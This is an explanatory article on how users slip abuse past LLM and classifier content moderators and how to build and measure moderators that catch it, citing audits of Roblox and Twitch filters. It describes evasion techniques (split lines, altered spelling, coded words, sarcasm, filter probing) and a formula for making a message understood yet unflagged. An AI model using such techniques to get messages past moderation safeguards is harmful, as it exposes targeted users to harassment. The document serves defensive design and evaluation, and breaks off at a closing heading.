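# How users evade LLM content moderators with sarcasm, coded language and split messages, and how to build and test moderators against it

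## What an LLM moderator sees and how its decisions are scored

Content moderation means deciding which posts and messages an online platform shows, hides or removes under its rules. Word lists, small classifiers and human reviewers once did nearly all of this work. Some platforms now also use LLM moderators, which are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, that decide whether a user's message breaks the rules. Users who want to abuse someone without losing their accounts turn to evasion, which means changing how they express a message so that the moderator allows it but readers still understand it. They alter spellings, agree on coded words, write mock praise, or split one insult over several lines. How well this works depends a good deal on what text the moderator receives and what the platform does with its decision.

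### One message through the system

For example, a player might type "dana is a flumper, nobody wants her here" in a team game's chat. "Flumper" is a made-up word that, in this example, is a bad insult on this server. The game sends the line to a moderator before anyone else sees it.

The simplest systems send the model only the message to be judged. *AI Text (LLM)*, Stream's documentation for a commercial moderation product, describes also sending a short account of the app, the customer's rules in plain language, and the last few messages of the conversation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a prompt template from Meta that also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Two moderators can therefore judge the same insult using quite different information.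 If Dana and the sender have been trading jokes for ten minutes, only a moderator that receives the earlier messages has any chance of recognizing this.

An LLM moderator gets its rules as text in the prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) covers an open model that labels content under whatever policy a developer supplies. The guide recommends that a policy include an instruction, definitions of key terms, lists of what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few short examples near the boundary. It gives the best length as 400 to 600 tokens, very roughly 300 to 450 words. Platforms' policies are far longer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words for the social network Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta.

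Cutting a policy down can make moderation decisions worse, though. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed enforcement rules to Bluesky's bare labels, general models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 (defined below) rose by up to 25%. OpenAI's figure comes from early testing of one model, so builders should treat it as a starting point and take their own measurements. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that rules in a prompt cannot fully govern what the model does. *Case as Judge* (2026) points to one reason: small changes in a policy's wording or layout can change the decision on the same message.

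The moderator may return a single digit (1 for a violation, 0 for none), the number of the broken rule, or a label with a sentence or two of justification. Meta's models return their reasoning, a label and a probability. The platform flags the message if the probability reaches a threshold, which engineers choose using a set of labelled examples. When a model reasons before it answers, its written reasoning often determines the label, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues found that this made the scores poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones, and as one remedy they sampled several lines of reasoning and averaged the results. It is therefore worth checking the spread of a moderator's scores before trying to tune it by moving the threshold.

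The platform then acts on the message. Stream's customers choose, for each rule, whether to keep the message, flag it, remove it, bounce it back to the writer, or "shadow" it, which normally means showing it only to its sender. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked text with hash marks. In *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), Roblox announced a milder treatment for swearing: AI rewrites the line in acceptable words, and everyone in the chat gets a notice. Repeat offenders face time-outs and suspensions. According to Roblox (2025), people still handle appeals, rare cases and complex investigations. Hash marks are better for Dana than the insult, but the sender sees them too and learns at once that the moderator caught that spelling.

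### Three kinds of moderator

An encoder classifier is a smaller model, such as BERT, that developers train on labelled examples. It reads the message and returns a score or label without generating text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that traditional trained classifiers never receive the policy. They have to infer the rule from the examples, and developers must retrain them when it changes. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows a typical output, with an overall flag plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Google's Perspective, a long-running service that scores comments for toxicity, closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool. Nobody will be able to rerun studies that used Perspective as a benchmark after that date.

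A guard model, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard, is a language model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, usually by category of harm. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes guard models that read a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, and return a verdict, sometimes with the category. Many guard models use a fixed list of harms that reflects their origins in checking chatbot conversations. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences that older hate and toxicity filters had passed. Of the sentences Llama Guard labeled unsafe, it classified 68.6% as intellectual property or privacy problems. Newer guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, read a policy that the developer writes.

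A general LLM, such as GPT or Gemini, can moderate messages without special training. The platform puts the policy, the message and any context into a prompt and asks for a verdict, so a rule change takes effect with the next message. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests a recent hybrid that reads written rules as an LLM does but returns only a choice, a probability or a score.

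Prompted LLMs cost far more to run than encoders. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) put encoders at $7 to $11 per million requests, and prompted GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 at $463 to $2,702. The task was sorting texts by topic, so these figures are only a rough guide for moderation. Roblox reports 6.1 billion chat messages a day. At those rates, checking them all would cost about $43,000 to $66,000 a day with encoders and about $2.8 million to $16 million with the LLMs. Smaller open models reduce the difference. In *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), judging a 1,000-byte message cost $0.00069 with GPT-4.1 and about a twentieth of that with Gemma 3 27B.

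Delay matters as much in live chat. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, found that simple classifiers built on embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) took less than 10 milliseconds per message on an ordinary processor, while LLM calls took 700 to 1,100. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old now, but newer models are not always faster. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* measured 0.6 seconds for GPT-4.1 and more than 13 for Claude Sonnet 4. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, found that guard models were about five times faster than general LLMs at the median when moderating content, while cost depended more on how the operator served the model than on whether it was a guard model or a general LLM.

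Platforms therefore combine several kinds of moderator. Roblox runs hand-written rules and small specialised models, and passes a message to a very large model only when the small ones give uncertain results. OpenAI also puts small classifiers in front of its internal policy-reading model in some domains, and *GMP* (2026) suggests that cheaper mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic. Roblox says its arrangement cut missed messages twentyfold, but that figure covers people sharing or asking for personal information, not harassment.

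If the small model in a stack is wrongly confident that "flumper" is harmless, the large model never gets the message, however good it is at recognising insults. A test of the LLM alone can therefore give excellent results even when the full system lets the messages from Dana's harasser through.

Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by researchers at Google, describe a similar division of labour across the four stages of what they call the abuse detection lifecycle. In labelling, LLMs write and annotate training examples. In detection, they take the grey-area cases, such as sarcasm, that faster models handle poorly. In review and appeals, they summarise evidence and draft explanations for human moderators, and in auditing they test the system for weak spots and bias. The survey covers published work and does not count how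 many platforms use LLMs, so it shows only that they have a plausible use at every stage. In detection, LLMs are still too expensive and slow for large platforms to run on every post. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* presented the survey as a finding about what platforms run, which is a stronger claim than it supports.

### Harassment, hate speech and toxicity

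Studies of moderation measure different things under similar names. Harassment is abuse aimed at a person. Hate speech attacks a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, or a person for belonging to one. Toxicity is a rude or hostile tone, whatever its target. The line about Dana is harassment. "Velnians ruin every town they move to" would be hate speech if Velnians were a real people. "This stupid map is trash" is toxic but abuses nobody. The tenth polite repetition in one evening of "we all think you'd be happier on another server, dana" is harassment, though it isn't toxic.

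Moderation systems define their categories differently. In OpenAI's categories, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment, because chess players are not a protected group and harassment can have any target, not only a person. Mazzoni and Failla note that datasets vary too. The Jigsaw collection of Wikipedia comments has six labels, from "toxic" to "identity hate". A dataset of Dota 2 game chat labels messages as clean, mildly toxic or strongly toxic, and OLID labels tweets as offensive or not. A model that finds nearly all the toxic comments in one of these datasets may still miss the polite message to Dana. Evasion makes this problem worse, because mock praise and coded words change a message's tone while keeping its target.

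### Messages between people and requests to a chatbot

Much of the published testing of guard models covers a different job, filtering what people ask a chatbot. A request to a chatbot is harmful because of what the writer hopes to get back, such as instructions for a weapon, whereas a message to Dana is harmful in itself. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their test of jailbreaks (wordings that try to slip a forbidden request past a chatbot's safeguards) because hateful prompts are mostly statements rather than clear requests. A guard model can therefore do well on such a test without being tested on any disguised insults.

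The disguises also differ. Someone can send a chatbot a request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, because the model can decode it. Dana can't read Base64 at a glance, so it works poorly for insulting her. People and models can both read words with swapped letters, so chatbot results on altered spelling should carry over fairly well to moderators. Coded words depend on what a group of human readers share, so chatbot tests are much less informative about them.

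Kath and colleagues report that models trained on social media comments do poorly on the abuse in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Conversely, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, which was designed to moderate chatbot conversations, did worse on Bluesky posts than the general-purpose model it was built from.

### Scoring the decisions

Suppose a moderator has judged 100 messages and people have checked every one. Twenty are harmful, and half of those are evasive.

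| Messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmful, evasive | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Suppose a moderator reviews 100 messages, 20 of them harmful, and flags 16, of which 12 are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 12 of 16, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the moderator flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 4 of 16, or 25%. The gap between these two rates grows as harmful messages become rarer.

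F1 rolls two kinds of error into one number, and a platform may care about them very differently. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, of which Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% unsafe, Bluesky's own moderation service had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. It made no false accusations and missed almost everything. Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. The F1 scores were 0.22 and 0.60, which makes Gemini look like the obvious choice until one notices that nearly half its flags were wrong. ("Unsafe" there includes sexual and graphic images, so these are not harassment figures.)

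Some papers instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful messages and the F1 for harmless ones. In the table, the F1 for harmless messages is 0.93, so the macro-F1 is 0.80. This makes the moderator look much better than its F1 of 0.67 for harmful messages does, even though its decisions are the same.

Attack success rate is the share of evasive messages that the moderator passes, which here is 7 of 10, or 70%. It equals 100% minus the recall on evasive messages. You can't see it from the overall recall of 60%, which averages 90% on plain messages with 30% on evasive ones. A test set with a smaller share of evasive messages would have produced a higher overall recall.

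The denominator needs checking too. If the ten evasive messages are rewrites of the ten plain ones, a researcher might count only the nine whose originals the moderator caught. If the rewrite of the tenth also got through, excluding it changes the rate from 7 of 10 to 6 of 9, or 67%. Another researcher might let the writer try each message five times and count a success if any version passes, which can raise the rate sharply even though the moderator hasn't changed.

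## Finding out how users get around a moderator

To measure an attack success rate, a tester needs evasive messages, and the ones researchers invent may look nothing like the ones users send. A better source is people who have just had a message blocked and still want to send it. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied such people in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. Roblox's chat filter replaces blocked text with hash marks.

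### How the Roblox audit worked

Roblox offers researchers no way to download its chat, so Kaushik and colleagues joined public servers of four popular games (Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue, Brookhaven and Royale High) and recorded 336 hours of screen video during 2024 and 2025. They covered both age settings, 9+ and 13+. Software then extracted the text of the chat window from the video, producing 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Hash marks covered all or part of 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

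The recordings show what other players saw, so they don't contain the words under the hash marks. The researchers had to infer what a player had tried to say from the lines before and after. They could learn very little from a row of hash marks alone, but they could often guess the word if the same player followed it with three oddly spelled lines.

The audit covered two questions, and the researchers chose their material differently for each. To find out what harmful talk gets through, they split the chat into blocks of 50 messages and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, pick out the unsafe blocks. They then read samples of these blocks themselves.

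To find out how users evade the filter, the researchers ignored the model's picks and looked for users with at least seven messages containing hash marks. They grouped these users by game and by how much of their chat the filter had blocked, then sampled users from each group. They read these users' messages and the lines around them until new users stopped revealing new techniques. By then they had read 12,612 messages from 94 users.

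### Six ways to send a blocked word

Suppose the filter blocks "flumper", and a player still wants Dana to read it. The audit found six techniques that this player might use.

The player can split the message, sending "dana is a", then "flum", then "per". A filter that checks each line separately never receives the whole insult. Players in the audit split whole sentences, just the blocked part of a sentence, and single words. One player asking for a phone number put the last letter of "number" on its own line. Kaushik and colleagues say splitting came up most often in the messages they reviewed, though they give no count for any technique. Joining the lines recovers the insult if the moderator can tell which lines belong together.

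Users who reword a message, which the audit calls "lexical retry", keep the content but phrase it differently. For example, "Dana is a flumper" might become "guess who flumps all day? dana". When the filter replaced one player's digits with hash marks, the player wrote the numbers out as words. When it hid another player's name at the end of a sentence, that player moved the name to the beginning, and it went through.

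Altered spelling changes the word itself, as in "flummper", "phlumper" or "flum.per". The audit lists look-alike characters separately as leet speak, as in "f1ump3r", where digits replace the letters they resemble. For a moderator, leet speak is a special case of altered spelling, because the original word is still recognisable in both.

A coded word replaces the original word entirely, as when a player writes "dana is such a 7" to people who know what 7 means. The coded words in the audit were fairly easy to guess. They were mostly short forms of common swear words, players used all of them for crude insults, and a stranger could often work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Closed groups can agree on words that are much harder to guess.

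The sixth technique is probing, which means trying one variant after another to find out what the filter allows. A player might send "flumper", then "flmpr", then "the word that starts with flum". One player in the audit, unable to get the name of a chat app through, tried an abbreviation, complained in the chat about the filter, and then described how the name began and ended. Besides getting a message through, as rewording does, successful probing teaches the player something about the filter that they can reuse or share with friends.

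Probing works because the sender also sees the hash marks, which Roblox shows to help users who don't know the rules. The company also reports that warnings and time-outs in the chat reduced filtered messages by 5% in experiments. That could mean that players behaved better or that they had learned which spellings pass. Penalties following abuse reports also fell, by 6%, which makes better behaviour more likely but doesn't prove it. Anyone running such an experiment should have people read a sample of the messages that passed before and after the change. Programs can also probe far faster than players can, so builders need to test for automated probing separately.

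The six techniques overlap. Kaushik and colleagues illustrate both splitting and coded words with one exchange, in which a player spread an insult over several lines and ended it with an abbreviation. A test set should therefore allow more than one label per message.

### Sarcasm, which the audit could hardly have found

The six techniques don't include sarcastic abuse, such as writing "great job dana, we're so lucky to have you" after Dana has lost the match for her team. This is because the audit only sampled users with at least seven hash marks. A filter that looks for forbidden language wouldn't block mock praise, so a player who relies on it collects no hash marks and never enters the sample.

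The closest evidence comes from a different kind of audit. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the machine-learning filter that the streaming site Twitch gives its streamers. The researchers sent messages from existing collections of hateful and harmless text to channels that nobody else could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. It flagged only 6% and 7% on two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation. The researchers then took 110 slur-free messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and AutoMod flagged all 110.

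Implicit hate is broader than sarcasm, so these figures don't estimate how often mock praise gets through. They suggest that a filter that relies on slurs will miss mock praise, because it contains none. When the researchers prompted large language models with Twitch's guidelines, the models did better than AutoMod, so an LLM moderator may also do better with mock praise.

A moderator also needs to know the context of a message, such as that Dana has just lost the match. Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless messages, it blocked the same 35. This suggests that AutoMod judges each message alone, but the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones. A more demanding test would add earlier messages that change what a later one means.

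In the Twitch audit, the researchers knew exactly what they had sent, so they could calculate recall, but they could only test disguises they already had. In the Roblox audit, players came up with the disguises themselves, but the researchers couldn't say how often these worked. A builder can watch real users first and then turn what they do into test messages.

### What the audit's numbers can't tell you

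The Roblox audit can't show how much abuse gets past the filter or which technique users prefer.

The 94 users are fewer than one in a thousand of those recorded, and the researchers picked them because the filter had caught them repeatedly. This leaves out people who gave up after one blocked message and people who evade the filter so well that it rarely catches them. A builder would most like to learn from the second group. The recordings also leave out private servers, where a group of friends might develop its own codes.

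Another problem with the counts of harmful conversations is that the model that selected them made many errors. On 2,000 human-labelled blocks, gpt-oss-120b had a precision of 31.9% and a recall of 71.4%, so about two-thirds of the blocks it flagged as unsafe were harmless, and it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. The researchers reduced the false alarms by keeping only the blocks it flagged with the most confidence. They checked 440 of these and found that 322 were unsafe. Kaushik and colleagues call their findings a lower bound on unsafe chat, which makes sense given what the model missed, but the published totals for each category still include false alarms. Of the 80 checked blocks labelled as sexual content, 41 were harmless.

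Reading text from video makes altered spelling especially hard to study, because a misread letter can look like a deliberate change. One of the paper's examples contains "mv name" where the player surely wrote "my name". In a two-hour check, the software recovered about 92% of the lines, and those lines were 97.4% similar to a person's transcription, or roughly one wrong character in 40.

The researchers also deleted lines that were more than 85% similar to another, to avoid counting the same message twice. This may have removed some of the retries the audit was meant to find. Ignoring case, "Dana is a flumper" and "dana is a flunper" differ in one character out of 17, which makes them 94% similar by the formula the paper uses to check its transcripts. Emoji were also captured poorly, so the list may understate their use as coded words.

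Roblox has changed its filter since the recordings. It said in March 2026 that the new version was better at catching leet speak and "more sophisticated attempts" to get around it, but gave no figures for either. Builders should use the audit as a list of evasions to test, without assuming which of them still work on Roblox.

The labelled test blocks were all in English, and the prompt told the model to treat other languages as safe. Moderation in other languages may well be worse. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reported that Roblox could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats and had switched chat off entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

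People who disguise words do not always mean harm. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that retell the plots of films. GPT-4o looked for words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, and Zhao checked its suggestions by hand, ending up with 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the creators used them. Many of the terms concerned violence or crime, which are common in film plots. Others were superlatives such as "first" and "most", which Chinese advertising law restricts. The creators were not harassing anyone, but disguised words they believed a platform would punish, whether or not it did. A moderator should therefore treat an altered spelling as a reason to look for the original word, and then judge the restored message.

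### What each technique changes

Users can evade a moderator by altering the characters in a word, choosing different words, writing messages that aren't meant literally, or splitting content across messages that the moderator judges separately. The method determines what the moderator needs to recover the meaning.

| Technique | Example | What changes | What would recover the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
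| Split message | "dana is a", "flum", "per" | The unit being judged | The sender's neighbouring lines, in order |
| Rewording | "guess who flumps all day? dana" | The vocabulary or word order | The sense of the whole sentence, and the blocked version if there was one |
| Altered spelling | "flummper", "flum.per" | The characters | Words that sound or look similar, and the rest of the sentence |
| Look-alike characters | "f1ump3r" | The characters | Knowing which characters stand in for which letters |
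| Coded word | "dana is such a 7" | The vocabulary | Examples of how this group uses the word |
| Sarcastic abuse | "so lucky to have you, dana" | The literal meaning | What has just happened, and how these people usually talk to each other |
| Probing | "flumper", "flmpr", "starts with flum" | Any of the above, from one attempt to the next | The sender's earlier attempts and the moderator's decision on each |

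A moderator that receives only the latest message can handle look-alike characters and most altered spelling. It is unlikely to catch a split message or a new coded word, however capable the model is, because the necessary information isn't in its input.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, measured how much this information helps with coded words. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define slang from a misogynist forum called Incels, and had experts on such groups mark the answers. Given only the word and an explanation of what in-group language is, the model got 44.7% of the definitions right. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, it got 90.3% right. The fuller instructions also named the forum and its ideology, so the posts don't deserve all the credit. Still, a moderator could have all of this information, and most receive none of it.

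### Readers have to understand the message too

A player can keep changing "flumper" until no moderator recognises it, but by then Dana may not recognise it either. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) use "modulation" to mean how much the writer has altered a message. They define Majority Understandable Modulation (MUM) as the level beyond which further changes still help the message escape detection but most of its recipients no longer understand it.

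Their formal definition starts with a single message and a particular group of readers. Let U(d) be the share of the group who recover the meaning after the writer has made d changes. The message's own threshold is the smallest d at which U(d) falls below one half, and MUM is the average of these thresholds over many messages. They model U(d) as an S-shaped curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the number of changes at which half the group still understands, and α says how sharply understanding drops around that point.

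If U(d) is the share of readers who understand a message after d changes, and D(d) is the chance that the moderator flags it, a writer who wants to be understood without being flagged should maximize U(d) × (1 − D(d)). In an invented example, everyone understands the plain message and the moderator flags it 95% of the time, so the product is 0.05. After two changes, 80% understand and the chance of a flag is 40%, which gives 0.48. After five, 10% understand and the chance of a flag is 5%, which gives about 0.10. The last three changes make a flag less likely, but so few readers understand the message that the product falls.

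To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short English sentences containing false claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o identified the words that had most influenced its own classification of each sentence. A researcher then altered up to five of them, one at a time, in seven ways, which made 700 versions. Seven language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each version as misinformation or not and tried to restore the altered words. A version counted as understood if the restored sentence was at least 95% similar to the original.

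Detection failed soonest with coded words. Half the sentences escaped detection after about 1.7 to 3.7 coded words, depending on the model. (The paper prints both 2.7 and 3.7 for GPT-4o-mini.) But comprehension failed even sooner, after 0.5 to 1.2 coded words. This was true for all seven models, so no number of coded words made the sentences both hard to detect and easy to understand.

Ordinary misspellings had little effect on either job for GPT-4o-mini, which still flagged more than 80% of the sentences with five misspelled words. The writer did best with spelling changes that produced a new word. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast stopped flagging half of these sentences after 3.0 to 3.7 changes, but could still restore most of the words after five changes.

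The paper defines MUM by understanding, but its opening chart marks MUM where most models stop detecting. Anyone quoting a MUM figure should therefore check which curve it comes from.

There are also good reasons not to apply these numbers to harassment. The readers were all models, and restoring the exact word is harder than getting the point. Someone can tell that "dana is such a 7" is an insult without being able to name the original word. The detectors also had an easier job than a chat moderator does. A sentence of 10 to 15 words about masks and oxygen still looks like misinformation when two of the words are strange, but in "dana is a flumper" only the strange word is hostile. On Twitch, Shukla and colleagues found that small changes to 50 sensitive phrases could cut AutoMod's recall from 100% to 4%. AutoMod probably understands text less well than the models in the MUM test, so it's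 unclear how much of the difference is due to the moderator and how much to the messages.

Two papers collected human judgments of how readable altered text is. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) had four people rate the readability of automatically altered toxic sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.5, for characters split into parts and for words cut to their initials, to 4.5, for a switch to traditional characters. The overall average was 3.94, but the researchers had removed sentences that scored below 3, so an unfiltered set would be harder to read. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) asked people which of two altered words was easier to read, and notes that legibility depends partly on the context and on what the reader already knows. There is no single number of changes at which people in general stop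 understanding.

### When only a few people need to understand

Fillies and colleagues assume that a writer on a large platform wants to reach as many people as possible. That assumption fits someone spreading false claims about vaccines, but someone harassing Dana may need only Dana to understand the message, or four friends who enjoy laughing at her.

The definition of MUM still works in this case because it always refers to a particular group of readers, but the threshold changes. Fillies and colleagues say that communities with shared references can follow heavier disguises, which means a larger β in the formula. They didn't test this, and the coded words in their experiment had no history that a model could have known. Their low thresholds apply to strangers seeing a code for the first time. If five friends agree beforehand that 7 means flumper, all five understand it from its first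 use. The need to be understood therefore limits a public campaign far more than it limits a small group picking on one person.

Small groups face other limits, because new members have to learn the code, and so does Dana if the insult is meant to hurt her. She can then explain it in a report. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), which collected dog whistles into a glossary, notes that these expressions can fall out of use when outsiders learn about them, and that insiders have very little incentive to explain them. A platform may therefore learn a code only from the person it was aimed at, or from seeing it in use. De Kock and colleagues could take ten examples of a word from the millions of public posts on the Incels forum, but five friends who say "7" twice a week on a private server may never give a moderator that many.

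## Rebuilding messages split over several lines

To rebuild a split message, a moderator needs only the few lines before it, which the platform already has, whereas it may need ten examples of a coded word to work out what the word means. Splitting was also the technique that Kaushik and Hasan saw most often, so a builder who can tackle only one evasion at first could reasonably start with splitting.

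### Why scoring each line fails

Suppose a player called Bo sends "dana is a", "flum" and "per" as three lines. The platform uses a classifier, f, to score each text from 0 to 1, and flags anything that scores 0.50 or more. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "dana is a" | 0.05 |
| "flum" | 0.10 |
| "per" | 0.20 |
| "dana is a flumper" | 0.90 |

A platform that scores lines separately acts only if at least one of them reaches the threshold. For lines m₁ to mₖ, the number that counts is the highest single score:

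max(f(m₁), f(m₂), …, f(mₖ))

Here that is 0.20, so all three lines go through, even though f gives the joined text 0.90. A more capable classifier would do no better, because "per" is harmless on its own.

Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would catch Bo, but it would also flag everyone else who types "per". Adding the three scores gives only 0.35. If the scores are treated as independent probabilities, the chance that at least one line is harmful is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.32. No formula that uses only the scores can solve this, because another player could send three innocent lines that also score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the formula would have to treat both players the same.

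Researchers sometimes use the highest-score rule too. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on conversations in which real chatbots had gone wrong. For systems that couldn't take a whole conversation, it counted an unsafe conversation as flagged if the system flagged any single message. This method can't find harm that appears only when several messages are read together.

Adding up scores does suit some slower kinds of harm. ROOST, a nonprofit that shares open safety tools, describes how Roblox's Sentinel adds up weak signals over a rolling window of a user's recent messages to find grooming, in which someone gradually wins a child's trust to abuse them. The method works when each message is slightly suspicious, but "flum" isn't suspicious at all.

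### How to join the lines

A moderator can rebuild Bo's message in six steps:

1. Group the sender's recent lines, and start a new group after a long pause, such as 15 seconds.
2. Skip other people's lines without ending the group.
3. Join the lines in two ways, with spaces and without.
4. Keep any line that the filter has masked, as evidence of what the sender was trying to say.
5. Score the newest line alone, then the newest two together, and so on up to a limit, such as four.
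6. If any of these runs reaches the threshold, decide which of its lines to act on.

The 15 seconds and the four lines are starting points. A builder can adjust them by checking the platform's logs for how long players pause mid-sentence and how many lines they split a sentence over.

Grouping by sender matters because other people may post between the parts of a split message. If Kit asks for a spare key between "flum" and "per", joining neighbouring lines regardless of sender produces nonsense. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) gives its model a fixed window of the preceding ten seconds of chat, which could contain many lines from strangers on a busy channel and nothing on a quiet one. A limit on the pause between one sender's lines works better in both cases.

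Another option is to keep everyone's lines and label who wrote them. Roblox does this in the second version of its PII Classifier, an encoder that looks for people sharing or requesting personally identifiable information, such as phone numbers. The software always labels the sender being checked "t" and the other speakers "s1", "s2" and so on, and puts a separator between turns. The model takes at most 512 tokens, so when a conversation is longer, the software drops the oldest turns to keep the newest message, which is the one the model has to judge.

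Joining the lines is awkward because Bo's message needs a space before "flum" and none after it. Joining with spaces gives "dana is a flum per", and joining without them gives "dana is aflumper". A word-list search would find "flumper" only in the second. Trying both options at every gap would produce eight versions of a four-line message. It takes less work to search the version without spaces for known words, and to show an LLM the separate lines with a note that a word may continue across a line break.

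Joining lines without spaces also creates words that nobody wrote. If a flum is a fruit in this game, a player might write "i found a flum" and then "perfect", which join to make "i found a flumperfect". Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall a famous mistake of this kind from 1996, when people from the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for AOL because a profanity filter reacted to four letters inside the town's name. A match in the version without spaces should therefore send the lines to an LLM for a closer look rather than block them automatically.

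Masked lines are more useful to a platform than to the researchers who audited Roblox, because the platform has the text under the hash marks. If the filter has just blocked "dana is a flumper", the moderator can check the next few lines for another attempt at the same message. Roblox (2025) used a similar clue to choose training examples for the first version of PII Classifier. Engineers picked unflagged conversations that came after flagged ones from the same user, because these were more likely to contain unusual wording that the filter had missed.

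The blocked text should stay out of the joined text, though. Otherwise, if Bo's next line is "ok sorry", the moderator scores "dana is a flumper ok sorry" and blocks the apology. The moderator can instead receive the blocked line separately, marked as already dealt with, and check whether the new lines repeat it. It should not treat every repeat as evasion, because the first block may have been a mistake. A player whose harmless warning was blocked will naturally try again, and the moderator would then block it a second time.

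Scoring several runs of consecutive lines helps because earlier chatter can dilute an insult. The moderator can skip runs that end before the newest line, since it scored those when their last lines arrived. A user can still interrupt an insult with a line such as "lol". An LLM that reads all the lines together may catch the insult anyway, but a word list won't unless the moderator also checks the text with some lines left out.

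The platform must then choose which lines to hide. If "flum per" already scores 0.85, it could hide those two lines and leave "dana is a", or hide all three. If it hides only "per", most of the insult stays on the screen. Stream says that its LLM engine blocks harmful content split across several messages, but its documentation gives no test results and describes applying an action to the new message. Customers should test what happens to the earlier ones. In every case, the platform should count the run as one offence, or Bo could get three penalties for an insult that would have earned one on a single line.

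### What joining costs

If a moderator scores runs of up to four lines, each new line needs four scorings instead of one. The first version of Roblox's PII Classifier receives more than 200,000 queries a second at peak times, and it answers 90% of them in under 100 milliseconds. Four scorings per query would mean more than 800,000 scorings a second. The system can score the runs at the same time, so the delay needn't grow fourfold, but the computing will cost more.

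When an LLM moderator has its policy in the prompt, most of the tokens it processes come from rereading the policy. Suppose the policy takes 500 tokens and each chat line takes 8. Judging one line uses 508 tokens. Four separate calls, with one, two, three and four lines, use 4 × 500 + 10 × 8 = 2,080 tokens, about four times as many. A single call with all four lines uses 532, only 5% more than judging one line. The builder then has to write the prompt so that the model decides whether the newest line completes a violation and which lines belong to it. The builder should also check that the model does this as accurately as it judges the same lines in separate calls.

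LLMs can also be too slow for live chat. Ponak and colleagues say PolicyLM, a small model that reads a platform's policy and returns only scores, is fast enough. Such a model could score joined lines against written rules without delaying the conversation.

Scoring a line more than once also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the moderator wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs, whatever their length, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in four runs is 1 − 0.995⁴, or 1.99%. On Roblox's 6.1 billion messages a day, nearly all of them harmless, that would mean about 120 million wrongly flagged lines instead of 30 million.

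The errors are usually correlated, because all four runs contain the newest line and the same model scores them. A harmless word that misleads the model in one run will probably mislead it in the others. If the errors overlap completely, the rate stays at 0.5%. If they never overlap, it reaches its maximum of 2%, or four times 0.5%. But this ceiling assumes that joined lines cause no more errors than single ones. They may well cause more, because engineers may have tuned the model on single messages, and joining produces accidents like "flumperfect".

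A harmless line that the model misreads also stays in that player's runs for the next three messages and may trigger false alarms on those too. One remedy is to flag a run only if the newest line pushes it over the threshold. The moderator can check this without any extra scoring, because it scored the run without the newest line when the previous message arrived.

### Judging conversations

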